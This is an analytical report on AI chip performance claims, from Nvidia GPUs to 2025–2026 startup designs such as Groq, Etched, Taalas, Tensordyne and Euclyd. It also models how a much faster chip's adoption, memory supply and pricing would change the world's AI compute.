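total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit width

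The rules count dense operations, multiply the speed by the number of bits in the format, and use whichever format gives the highest result. Halving the bits normally doubles the speed, which leaves the score unchanged. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both FP16 (990 × 16) and FP8 (1,980 × 8).

| Chip | Dense peak, trillions per second | Bits | Product | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 21.2 | 16 | 339 | – |
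| V100 | 125 | 16 | 2,000 | 5.9x |
| A100 | 624 | 8 | 4,990 | 2.5x |
| H100 | 1,980 | 8 | 15,800 | 3.2x |
| GB200 | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 2.5x |
| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 1.5x |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 2.3x |

The measure also works on older claims. It reduces the first TPU's lead over a K80 die in peak throughput from 33x to 8x, which is the lead at equal precision.

The product can be much lower in some formats than in others. Rubin's is only 64,000 in FP16, so a developer who needs 16 bits gets less than half of what the table implies. The product also ignores memory, so Patel and Nishball divide it by memory bandwidth. With bandwidth in trillions of bytes per second, the result is about 4,700 for the H100, 5,000 for the GB200 and 7,300 for Rubin in FP8 or FP4. Software written for the H100 could therefore keep the GB200's arithmetic units about as busy, but on Rubin it would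 have to do roughly 50% more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

Sparsity can explain why Epoch AI gives the H100 a 59x gain from FP32 to INT8, about twice the ratio in its own table. Nvidia's peak INT8 rate for the H100 with sparsity is 3,958 trillion operations per second, and dividing that by the faster H100's 67 trillion in FP32 gives 59.1. A mix-up between versions of the chip fits much less well, because the slower H100 in the table, with 51 trillion operations per second in FP32, gives only 39x.

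The 59x therefore divides into three parts:

59 = 2 (sparsity) × 4 (8 bits instead of 32) × 7.4 (matrix units)

The slip seems to affect only that sentence. Epoch AI's table lists dense INT8 figures for both the H100 and the A100, so its average gain of 13x for INT8 should not include the extra factor of two. The ratio is also a poor guide to other chips. In the same table, Blackwell Ultra is only twice as fast in INT8 as in FP32, because Nvidia cut most of its INT8 capacity.

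## Claims awaiting evidence: architectures announced in 2025 and 2026

Independent testers can check Nvidia's multiples because customers already run the chips. Many of the largest multiples announced in 2025 and 2026 are harder to check because the hardware is still in fabrication, in a laboratory or with a single customer. The companies behind them promise gains of 10x to 100x, and one research chip reportedly reached 478x. Each design differs from a GPU in where it stores the weights, how many kinds of model it can run, how it multiplies, how it arranges its processors, or whether it calculates digitally.

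### Memory on the die

The American companies Groq and Cerebras store a model's weights on the chip in SRAM, the fast memory that other designers use mainly for caches. Nvidia now sells Groq's design as the Groq 3 LPX. According to Tensordyne, a rival startup, Nvidia took over the technology in December 2025 in a licensing and hiring deal worth about $20 billion.

Each Groq 3 chip has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 trillion bytes per second, according to NVIDIA. That is nearly eight times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. The table compares whole racks.

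| | Groq 3 LPX, 256 chips | Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | LPX relative to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 128 GB | about 20,000 GB | 1/160 |
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes per second | 40,000 | about 1,400 | 29x |
| Peak in FP8, trillion FLOP/s | 315,000 | about 1,260,000 | 1/4 |

These ratios explain why on-die memory raises per-user speed much more than total output. With 8-bit weights, a chip does two operations per user for each byte it reads. The LPX rack can do about eight operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so four users sharing each weight are enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. The Rubin rack needs about 450 users. With a few users, the LPX rack could in principle serve each one up to 29 times as fast as the Rubin rack. Arithmetic sets the limit when there are hundreds of users, and the Rubin rack can do four times as much of it. An LPX rack would have to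 cost a quarter as much as a Rubin rack to match its throughput per dollar at that load.

Limited memory capacity adds to the cost. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB in 4-bit form, so its weights alone fill eight LPX racks. Users' stored context also takes up space and grows with every token. Nvidia therefore uses Rubin GPUs to read the prompt and handle attention, which needs the stored context, and Groq chips to run the experts. The two exchange intermediate results for every token. Tensordyne reports that Nvidia's chief executive showed prices of up to $150 per million tokens for a 2-trillion-parameter model at 800 tokens per second, far above what most users pay for slower service.

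Cerebras avoids some of the communication between chips by making one chip out of a whole silicon wafer. Willison (2024) notes that its WSE-3 is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 GB of memory, and he got 1,833 tokens per second from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An H100 running the same model in 16-bit form could generate about 200 tokens per second for one user. The wafer was about nine times as fast for one user but used 57 times as much silicon. It has to serve many users at once to justify its cost.

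Unlike the Groq chips, the wafer can also train models. Cerebras rates it at 125,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is about 126 times the H100's dense 16-bit peak but at most 2.2 times as much per unit of area.

### Chips for one kind of model

Etched, a California startup, announced a chip called Sohu in June 2024 that would run only transformers. Etched claimed that a server with eight of these chips would produce 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B and replace 160 H100s. TechPowerUp (2024) gives the baselines as 25,000 tokens per second for eight H100s and 43,000 for eight B200s, though Etched had estimated the B200 figure. The claimed gain was therefore 20x over the H100s and 12x over the B200s.

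Etched based its argument on a count of transistors. An H100 has about 270,000 multiply-add circuits in its tensor cores. At 10,000 transistors each, these use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3%. Etched said that a chip without the circuits for programmability could fit far more arithmetic circuits and keep over 90% of them busy. However, much of the other 97% supplies the multipliers with data, and a transformer chip needs those transistors too.

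The claim implies a less extreme chip than the transistor count suggests. Llama 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token. If the 500,000 tokens include the prompts, each Sohu would do 8,750 trillion operations per second, which at 90% utilization requires a peak of 9,700 trillion. By the same calculation, the H100s in the baseline ran at 22% of their FP8 peak. The 20x then consists of

4.9 (higher peak) × 4.1 (higher utilization) = 20

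Commenters in *New fast transformer inference ASIC*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that Sohu had only 1.8 times the H100's memory bandwidth and three quarters of the B200's. Its gain over the H100 on memory-bound work would therefore be less than twofold. Etched had already addressed this objection. Its test used 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers, so a system could process a whole prompt together with single tokens from 127 other conversations. Such a batch needs about 1,400 operations per byte, more than enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

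That answer depends on the workload. AI agents also read far more than they write, but Tensordyne says the system has already processed and stored 90% to 95% of their input. It fetches this stored context from memory instead of repeating the arithmetic. Agents therefore use less of the arithmetic capacity that Sohu was supposed to add and more of the memory bandwidth that it lacked.

Etched has since changed its design. *Frontier Inference Clusters*, which the company published in June 2026, no longer mentions a transformer-only chip or a multiple over Nvidia. It describes a memory pool that many chips share, and arithmetic circuits that run at less than half the usual voltage. Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter. Transistors also switch more slowly at lower voltage, so the chip needs more of them to do the same work in the same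 time. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of the energy an H100 uses per FP16 operation. If only that part fell to a quarter, the whole chip would become 1.2 times as efficient. If all its circuits could run at half voltage, the gain would be fourfold. Etched says its chips sustain more than 80% of their peak on large models without overheating, while others often manage less than half.

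Etched's first rack reached a customer in August 2026, according to the company's *From Zero to One* (2026). The customer, the trading firm Jane Street, said it was pleased with the early results. Jane Street also led the funding round that Etched announced the same day, according to The Next Web's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*. Neither company published performance figures with the announcement, and eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* reported that Etched had released no third-party benchmarks by mid-2026.

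Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds the weights of a single model into the chip. Because the weights never change, they don't need rewritable memory and don't have to be moved to a separate arithmetic unit. The company's first chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B and has around 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight for both storage and arithmetic, whereas SRAM normally uses six to store a single bit.

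The chip exists, and developers can use it through an online service. Bajic claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it produces 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly 10 times the previous best, and that it costs 20 times less to build and uses 10 times less power. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* lists about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras and 600 for Groq on the same model, which makes the gain over Cerebras 8.5x. The gain over a GPU is well above tenfold. A B200 has to read 8 GB of 8-bit weights for each token, which limits it to about 1,000 tokens per second for one user without techniques that predict several tokens at once.

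When many users share a B200, it has enough FP8 arithmetic to generate a total of about 280,000 tokens per second on this model. At a tenth of that rate, it would still generate more tokens than one HC1 user receives. Bajic gives no total throughput for an HC1 serving many users, so the case that it produces more output per dollar depends on his cost and power figures.

The HC1 also loses some accuracy. Taalas stored the weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledges that the model performs worse than it does on a GPU. The next generation will use a standard 4-bit format. Users can choose the context length and add small sets of trained adjustments, but they cannot replace the model.

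A new model requires new chips. Channel Insider's *AMD to Acquire Taalas, Expand AI Inference Roadmap* reports that Taalas needs to change only a few of the chip's layers and expects the change to take about two months. The old chips then lose most of their value. If an operator replaced the chips every year but would have kept GPUs for five years, the 20x advantage in building cost would shrink to 4x. Llama 3.1 was about a year and a half old when the HC1 appeared.

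Model size is the other difficulty. At the HC1's density, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need 250 chips, an eighth as many as the Groq chips needed to hold it in 4-bit form. Taalas plans to put a leading language model on its denser second generation this winter. In August AMD agreed to buy the company and said it would combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026), an arrangement much like Nvidia's with Groq.

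### Logarithmic arithmetic

Tensordyne's chip, Napier, multiplies numbers by adding their logarithms, so 8 × 16 becomes 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷. But a matrix multiplication also has to add up the products, and numbers are hard to add as logarithms, so the chip has to convert every product back to an ordinary number. Tensordyne says that in earlier designs these conversions cancelled the savings from the simpler multiplication.

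Tensordyne starts from an approximation that costs almost nothing:

log₂(1 + x) ≈ x, for x between 0 and 1

The chip uses the fraction in a floating-point number as the number's approximate logarithm. To multiply 1.5 by 1.5, it adds 0.5 and 0.5 and gets 1, which stands for 2¹ = 2. The correct answer is 2.25, so the error is 11%. Tensordyne's first chip, a 7-nanometer design for smaller models, needed models specially trained to tolerate such errors. Napier adds a small correction circuit that the company says brings the error below 0.08%, about the precision of FP16. The company also says its approach cuts the area needed for arithmetic by two thirds and the power by four fifths.

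Tensordyne's headline claim compares its Napier rack with an Nvidia GB300 rack, both running DeepSeek-R1 at 210 tokens per second per user. It reports 363,000 tokens per second for Napier and 27,400 for the GB300, a 13x gain. Per megawatt, it reports 3 million tokens per second for Napier and 183,000 for the GB300, a gain it rounds up to 17x. The Nvidia figures are InferenceX measurements from April 2026, while the Napier figures come from simulations.

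Little of the 13x can come from logarithmic arithmetic. A Napier chip peaks at 2,110 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, about the same as a 2022 H100, because Tensordyne used the chip area this arithmetic saved for memory and communication. The rack has 288 Napier chips, giving it 1.7 times the GB300 rack's FP8 peak and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Even if memory bandwidth accounts for 2.4x, the remaining factor of 5.6 has to come from elsewhere.

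Tensordyne's own explanation is the delay when chips exchange data. It describes a 2-trillion-parameter model that requires 232 exchanges per token, one after another. The delay alone then limits the speed for one user:

maximum speed = 1 / (exchanges per token × delay per exchange)

With Napier's promised delay of 1.5 microseconds, the limit is about 2,900 tokens per second. Tensordyne puts the delay on Nvidia's links at 10 to 13 microseconds, which would lower the limit to 330 to 430. A GB300 rack that has to serve each user at 210 tokens per second would therefore spend much of its time waiting, and its throughput would be low. When each user is served more slowly, the delay matters less, and Napier's lead should be closer to the 1.7x to 2.4x in its specifications.

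SemiAnalysis argues that new custom chips should be compared with Rubin rather than Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin at about four times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 200 tokens per second. Against Rubin, Tensordyne's claimed 17x advantage would fall to roughly 4x. Rubin will also have had more software work by the time Napier arrives. Napier is now in fabrication, and TweakTown's *US AI startup Tensordyne claims 3nm Napier chip outperforms NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that Tensordyne aims to ship systems in 2027.

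Tensordyne says that existing models need no retraining or calibration to run on its hardware, and that it has checked this in exact emulations of models up to DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. XPU.pub's *Tensordyne Napier* still counts the work of adapting models as a drawback, but says that a tenfold cost advantage would make it worthwhile.

### Many small processors beside their memory

Euclyd, a Dutch startup, uses ordinary digital arithmetic. To save energy on moving data, it puts 16,384 small custom processors in one package with 1 TB of its own type of memory. eeNews Europe's *Euclyd unveils CRAFTWERK exascale inference architecture* reports the company's claim that the system would produce 100 times as many tokens per joule as the leading alternatives, at one hundredth of the cost per token. Both figures come from a model of how the system would run Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

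Euclyd's planned rack would have a peak of 1.02 × 10¹⁸ FP4 operations per second and draw 125 kilowatts, which is 8.2 trillion operations per second per watt. A GB300 rack has about the same FP4 peak. Tensordyne's per-megawatt comparison implies that the GB300 rack draws 150 kilowatts, which gives 7.2 trillion per watt. Euclyd's peak performance per watt would be 1.1 times as high.

Almost all of the 100x therefore has to come from utilization. Euclyd projects 7.68 million tokens per second on Maverick, which uses 17 billion parameters per token. This would take about a quarter of the rack's peak compute, which is plausible with many users. For the GB300 to be 100 times less efficient per joule, it would have to run at about 0.3% of its peak. It does fall that low when each user gets text very fast, and the 27,400 tokens per second in Tensordyne's comparison amount to about 0.2% of peak.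 But Euclyd's projection is for total output, so the fair comparison is a GB300 shared by hundreds of users, which reaches a much higher share of its peak.

Samsung made Euclyd's first working chip on an older 8-nanometer process. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) reports that the chip ran a complete language model in the laboratory at 4.1 picojoules per multiply-add. The article presents this as a demonstration of the 100x efficiency gain, but an H100 at its rated power and peak throughput uses about 1.4 picojoules per multiply-add in FP16 and 0.7 in FP8. The comparison is rough because it sets a laboratory measurement against a specification, and the chips were made on different processes. Euclyd expects less than 1 picojoule on a 2-nanometer process, which would be a good result but still within a factor of two of the H100, a GPU from 2022.

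IO+'s *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem* described Euclyd's 100x figure as a projection before the chip existed, and the figure is still a projection for the full system. Euclyd expects early deliveries in 2027 and 2028 and full production in 2028.

### Analog chips and the cost of conversion

A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance can be set and then stays as it is, so it can store a weight. In a grid of memristors, each row carries an input as a voltage. The current through each cell is the voltage times the cell's conductance (the inverse of its resistance), and the currents in each column add up on the shared wire:

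column current = Σ (voltage × conductance)

The grid thus multiplies a whole matrix by a list of inputs in one step, without fetching any weights. Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences used this principle in a chip reported in July. *A New AI Chip Is Reportedly 478× Faster Than an NVIDIA GPU* (Elmarhar, 2026) reports speedups of 50x to 478x over an unnamed Nvidia GPU. These speedups apply only to neurodynamic computing, in which a network's state changes continuously until it settles on an answer.

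Language models suit analog grids less well because of the conversions. The rest of the system is digital, so a converter has to turn each input into a voltage, and another has to measure each column's current and turn it back into a number. The energy is roughly

energy per multiply-add = energy in the cell + (conversions per column × energy per conversion) / rows

Suppose a grid has 128 rows and works with 8-bit numbers. A memristor can reliably hold perhaps 2 bits, so each weight takes up four cells in separate columns. If the inputs enter one bit at a time, to keep the currents easy to measure, each result needs 4 × 8 = 32 conversions. A good converter uses around 10 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) for each level it can distinguish, so an 8-bit conversion with 256 levels takes about 2.6 picojoules. That comes to

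32 × 2.6 / 128 ≈ 0.65 picojoules per multiply-add

An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules in total for an 8-bit multiply-add. In this example, conversion alone uses nearly that much, even if the analog multiplication uses no energy. Designers can reduce the conversion energy with taller grids or coarser converters, but each sum then loses more precision. Every additional bit of precision at least doubles the energy of a conversion.

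Detailed designs show the same problem. Researchers at the University of Utah and Hewlett Packard Labs designed ISAAC, a memristor accelerator, in 2016. The converters that read its columns used 58% of the power in each processing tile, so removing all other power use would have made the tile only 1.7 times as efficient.

Neurodynamic tasks can avoid most of this conversion because the grid's outputs can go straight back in as inputs in analog form, leaving only the starting values and the final answer to convert. A language model, by contrast, performs other operations between its matrix multiplications, and attention multiplies by stored context that changes with every token. Memristors are slow to rewrite and wear out, which rules out such frequent changes and makes training even harder.

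Photonic chips use light instead of currents and also need converters. The best-documented one comes from the American company Lightmatter, which described it in *Nature* in 2025. It ran image networks and the language model BERT with nearly the accuracy of ordinary digital hardware, an advance for analog computing. It did 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit block format on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt. An H100 reaches 1.4 trillion per watt at its FP16 peak.

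Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise to draw samples from a probability distribution, whereas digital chips have to imitate that randomness with arithmetic. In a 2025 paper, the startup Extropic estimated that its design could match a GPU on a simple image-generation test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The test used small grayscale pictures of clothing, and the estimate comes from a model of the planned hardware, supported by measurements on small circuits. To benefit, developers would need models that work by repeated random sampling, and nobody has shown that such models can compete with large language models.

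### What earlier claims delivered

Several startups made similar promises before 2025. They usually did deliver hardware, but it was much less exceptional than they had first announced. Graphcore, a British company that put 900 MB of SRAM on each of its second-generation chips, had advertised gains of 10x to 100x before its first product. In the MLPerf training round of December 2021, 16 of its chips trained the image network ResNet-50 in about 28 minutes, roughly the same time as eight A100s, so each chip did about half as much work as an A100. SoftBank bought the company in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put into it.

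Mythic, an American startup, stored weights as analog values in flash memory. Its 2021 chip was rated at 25 trillion 8-bit operations per second at about 3 watts, about five times the A100's peak per watt. But it could hold only 80 million weights, enough for a camera that recognizes objects but far too few for a language model. Mythic ran out of money in 2022 and resumed work after new investment in 2023. In December 2025 it raised $125 million and advertised its next chips as having a 100-fold energy advantage over GPUs.

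In 2021 Lightmatter said that its photonic chip, Envise, would run BERT five times as fast as an A100 on a sixth of the power, which would make it 30 times as efficient. The processor the company documented in 2025 had about the same peak efficiency as an A100. Lightmatter has since concentrated on using light to connect other companies' chips. Light is better suited to moving data over a distance than to arithmetic, because the data has to be converted only once at each end.

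Etched made its first delivery 26 months after its announcement, and the product it delivered differs from the one it announced. Etched wrote in 2024 that its chips would be useless if another architecture replaced transformers. StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* reports that by August 2026 Etched's systems were running "non-transformer designs". Etched evidently gave up part of the specialization on which the 20x depended because customers valued flexibility.

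Delay weakened these claims even where the engineering worked, because Nvidia's chips kept improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit performance doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip that would be ten times as fast as its rivals today would be less than four times as fast if it shipped two years late. Sohu's implied peak of 9,700 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 would have been twice that of a B200, but Rubin, with two dies, now reaches about 17,500 trillion.

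### Which mechanisms could pass the test

A tenfold gain is most credible for the speed at which one user receives text. Taalas has achieved it on a small model, and on-die memory can come close on larger models if the buyer pays for enough chips. No published measurement shows a 2025 or 2026 design achieving a tenfold gain in total inference output over the best GPU of its day.

| Mechanism | Training | Inference |
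|---|---|---|
| Memory on the die | No: little more arithmetic per unit of area | Yes for per-user speed; unlikely for total output |
| Weights wired into the chip | Impossible, since the weights cannot change | Yes for per-user speed; possible per dollar if the model stays in use |
| Low-voltage arithmetic | Several-fold at most | Several-fold; more at high per-user speeds |
| Logarithmic arithmetic | About twofold from the arithmetic | Only at high per-user speeds |
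| Small processors beside memory | No sign of it in the specifications | Only at high per-user speeds |
| Memristors and photonics | No | No for language models; yes for some special tasks |
| Thermodynamic sampling | Only for a different type of model | Only for a different type of model |

Training is harder to improve because GPUs already do it fairly well. It processes many examples at once, so the chip reuses each weight many times and memory bandwidth matters less. If GPUs run at 40% utilization, in the middle of Epoch AI's range, perfect utilization would give a 2.5x gain. Any further gain has to come from more arithmetic per unit of area or energy. Tensordyne claims about twice the arithmetic density of other chips, which together with perfect utilization would give 5x.

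Low-voltage arithmetic comes closest to a tenfold gain in training, because it is not specific to inference. If all of a chip's circuits ran at half voltage and utilization rose from 40% to 80%, the same power would support eight times as much computation. Both conditions are very optimistic. Etched lowers the voltage only in its arithmetic circuits, and many delays in training come from communication between thousands of chips, which a lower voltage does not speed up.

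Larger gains would probably require several changes at once. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by researchers from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and AMD, aims to make training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. It proposes stacking memory and arithmetic in three dimensions, so that data travels much shorter distances, and redesigning models to need less computation. It also warns against relying too heavily on hardware alone. Spread evenly, the goal would mean doubling efficiency every year, or a tenfold gain every 3.3 years, and part of that gain would come from the models rather than the chips.

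## Deployment data: how a faster chip changes the total supply of compute

A chip that passed the tenfold test would increase the world's AI compute tenfold only after customers had bought it in large numbers. Factories need time to raise output, developers need time to adapt their software, and the seller can charge more for a better chip. Suppose a new chip offered 30 times the performance per dollar and accounted for 2%, 10% and 40% of AI chip spending in its first three years. Total compute would then be about 1.3, 2.6 and 7.6 times what it would otherwise have been.

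### How fast new generations spread

Recent generations from Nvidia and Google took three to seven quarters to make up more than half of their maker's total compute. The first two rows come from Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia chips in use, and the last two are sums of its quarterly sales estimates.

| Generation | First shipments | More than half of maker's compute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | Q2 2020 | Q3 2021 | 5 quarters |
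| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | Q3 2022 | Q2 2024 | 7 quarters |
| Google TPU v6e | Q3 2024 | Q2 2025 | 3 quarters |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Q4 2024 | Q3 2025 | 3 quarters |

New generations of chips soon make up most of the stock of compute because the stock grows so fast. If it grows 3.3x a year, 70% of it is less than a year old at any time. Epoch AI finds that growth in the compute sold each quarter has slowed, from roughly 6x in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since 2024.

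Even a chip generation that comes to supply most of the compute raises the total by less than its speedup over the previous generation. Hopper's share of Nvidia compute rose from 3% in early 2023 to 77% at the end of 2024, when the total was about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. An H100 has 3.2 times the peak performance of an A100. If Nvidia had sold one A100 in place of each Hopper chip, the total would have been about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. More than two years after Hopper first shipped, the total was therefore 2.1 times what it would have been with A100s.

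The largest clusters switch to new chips more slowly than sales do. According to IFP, a US think tank, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025, although Blackwell already had nearly twice Hopper's installed compute. Academic research lags further. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 citations of the A100 in research papers, compared with 902 of Blackwell chips.

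Chipmakers also announce products well before they sell them. Nvidia presented its Rubin system in January 2026 but had recorded no revenue from it when its fiscal quarter ended in July.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips each accounted for about half of all AI chip spending in their first four quarters. Chips from other designers have spread far more slowly, even when they looked like better value. Epoch AI puts the peak performance per dollar of Google's TPU v6e in mid-2025 at 5.8 times that of the H100, compared with 1.7 times for Nvidia's GB200. Yet the TPU v6e never accounted for much more than 6% of quarterly spending. Amazon's Trainium2, with about 4.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, accounted for 1% of spending in 2024 and 2% in 2025.

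The comparison favors Google and Amazon because Epoch AI prices their chips at what the two companies pay to have them made. Outside customers could rent the chips but, until recently, could not buy TPUs. Still, a cheap chip can add substantially to the supply of compute with a small share of spending. In the second quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e accounted for 6% of spending but about a fifth of all the compute sold.

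### Number formats and software

Part of a new chip's gain often depends on a shorter number format, which developers take several years to adopt. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable models. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models around their third year and became the default within five years. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it will be standard by around 2028, about six years after the first H100s shipped.

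Those figures count models, not compute. Epoch AI notes that the first models to use a new format tend to be among the largest of their year, so the format's share of training compute probably rises faster than its share of models. Many leading developers no longer publish which formats they use, which makes recent adoption harder to measure.

A chip with a new architecture also needs new versions of the software around the model. SemiAnalysis explains that, for AI agents, this software has to move some of the stored context to slower memory and back efficiently. A test with prompts of fixed length mostly doesn't measure this, so a new chip can do well on such a test and still be slow at agent work.

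### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins a chip's dies to that memory, limited how many AI chips the industry could make in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of the output of advanced logic dies, which do the arithmetic.

Packaging was the tighter constraint at first, and its capacity roughly doubled during 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major suppliers have effectively sold out and that the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have offered to pay for new production lines. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

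A memory shortage limits how many chips can be made, so its effect depends on how much memory each new chip needs. If a 30x chip used the same amount as a B300, manufacturers could make one in place of each B300 and get the full gain. But much AI work is memory-bound, so designers would probably add memory to keep 30 times the arithmetic units busy. If each chip needed five times as much memory, the same supply would be enough for only a fifth as many chips.

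Designs that keep a model's weights on the die avoid this bottleneck and instead need more logic dies. AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for those dies, but Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become scarcer too, as Rubin and other new chips move to 3-nanometer manufacturing.

### What the seller keeps

Performance per dollar has risen less than performance per chip in Nvidia's recent products, because prices rose as well. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of typical prices and measures performance as peak speed times bit width.

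| Chip | Typical price | Performance step | Price step | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | – | – | – |
| H100 | $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 | 3.2x | 2.5x | 1.3x |
| GB200 | $37,000 | 2.5x | 1.3x | 1.9x |
| GB300 | $43,000 | 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.3x |

The GB300 has 12 times the performance of the A100 but only about 3.4 times the performance per dollar. Nvidia has a lot of freedom in setting these prices. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive put its price at $30,000 to $40,000.

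A chip that did the work of 30 GB200s could replace $1.1 million worth of them, so its maker could charge several hundred thousand dollars and still undercut them. High demand makes it easier to charge that price, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

However, competition from a new architecture could make compute cheaper even if few customers bought the new chips. SemiAnalysis argues that AI companies benefit from the TPU's lower costs before they turn one on, presumably because the option of switching to TPUs helps them negotiate with Nvidia.

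### A worked example

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute starts at 1 and would double every year without the new chip. The new chip offers 30 times the performance per dollar of the alternatives. If it takes a share *s* of a year's spending, it multiplies the compute bought that year by

m = (1 − s) + 30 × s = 1 + 29 × s

Because the stock doubles, half of the trend level at the end of each year comes from that year's purchases and half from earlier ones. The ratio of the actual stock to its trend level is therefore an average:

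ratio this year = (ratio last year + m) / 2

1. In year one, the chip takes 2% of spending, so m is 1.58. The ratio is (1 + 1.58) / 2 = 1.3.
2. In year two, it takes 10%, so m is 3.9. The ratio is (1.29 + 3.9) / 2 = 2.6.
3. In year three, it takes 40%, so m is 12.6. The ratio is (2.6 + 12.6) / 2 = 7.6.

The world's stock of compute would be about four months ahead of its trend after the first year, 17 months ahead after the second and 35 months ahead after the third. It would reach ten times its trend level only in the fourth year.

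Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Stock would grow 2.5x a year instead of 2x | 1.3 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Immature software halves the gain to 15x | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Other chips improve 49% a year, the new one does not | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Seller raises the price tenfold, spending shares unchanged | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
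| Chip takes 50%, 80% and 100% of spending | 8.3 | 16 | 23 |

The 49% is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast performance per dollar has improved since 2023. A new chip keeps its 30x lead only if its maker improves it just as fast.

The price row assumes that buyers spend the same amount and get a tenth as many chips. If factory output is the limit, the seller can sell just as many chips at the higher price. The new chips would then take 20% of first-year spending instead of 2%, leaving less money for other chips, and the stock would be 1.2 times its trend level.

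The last row matters most. Its first two shares are close to Blackwell's, which took 51% of spending in its first four quarters and 79% in the next. If Nvidia introduced a 30x chip, made it on existing production lines and sold it at the assumed price, the world's compute could be eight times its trend level within a year. The 2% in the original example is closer to the first-year shares of the TPU v6e and Trainium2. The later shares of 10% and 40% are optimistic for a newcomer's chip.

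### When one laboratory buys the first year's output

A faster chip can affect a single buyer's compute much more than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has compute equal to about 1.7 million H100s, measured by peak performance. That is roughly a tenth of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

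Suppose a laboratory with a tenth of the world's compute, and a tenth of the spending on it, buys all the new chips in year one. If the world's compute at the start of the year is 1, the laboratory starts with 0.1 and would normally add another 0.1. The new chips take a fifth of its budget, or 2% of world spending, and add 0.6. The rest of its budget adds 0.08. It ends the year with 0.78 instead of 0.2, which is 3.9 times its trend level and 30% of the world's compute. The world total is only 1.3 times its trend level.

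A smaller laboratory would gain more. One with 3.2% of the world's compute would end the year at ten times its trend level, after spending about five eighths of its budget on the new chips. A forecaster interested in the most capable model should therefore look at who has reserved the first chips as well as total supply.

Large exclusive orders happen, but they usually cover only part of a chip's output. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic agreed to take at least a million TPUs. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts TPU shipments through Broadcom, Google's main TPU partner, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has arranged with two investment firms to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

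### Comparison with algorithmic progress

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so they can have the same effect as a better chip. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the pace of this improvement by putting the results of many benchmarks on one capability scale, then using data on training compute to distinguish gains due to better software from those due to more compute. Epoch AI summarizes the result as a sixfold drop each year in the training compute needed for a given capability.

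At that rate, the time that algorithms need to match a hardware gain is

years = ln(hardware gain) / ln(6)

A 10x hardware step equals about 15 months of algorithmic progress, a 30x step about 23 months, and a 100x step about 31 months. The GB200's 1.9x gain in performance per dollar equals just over four months.

Algorithms improve alongside compute, so a hardware step shifts a forecast even less. If frontier training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 6x, their combined effect grows 30x a year. A 10x hardware step then brings a milestone forward by about eight months, compared with 17 months if the forecaster counts only compute.

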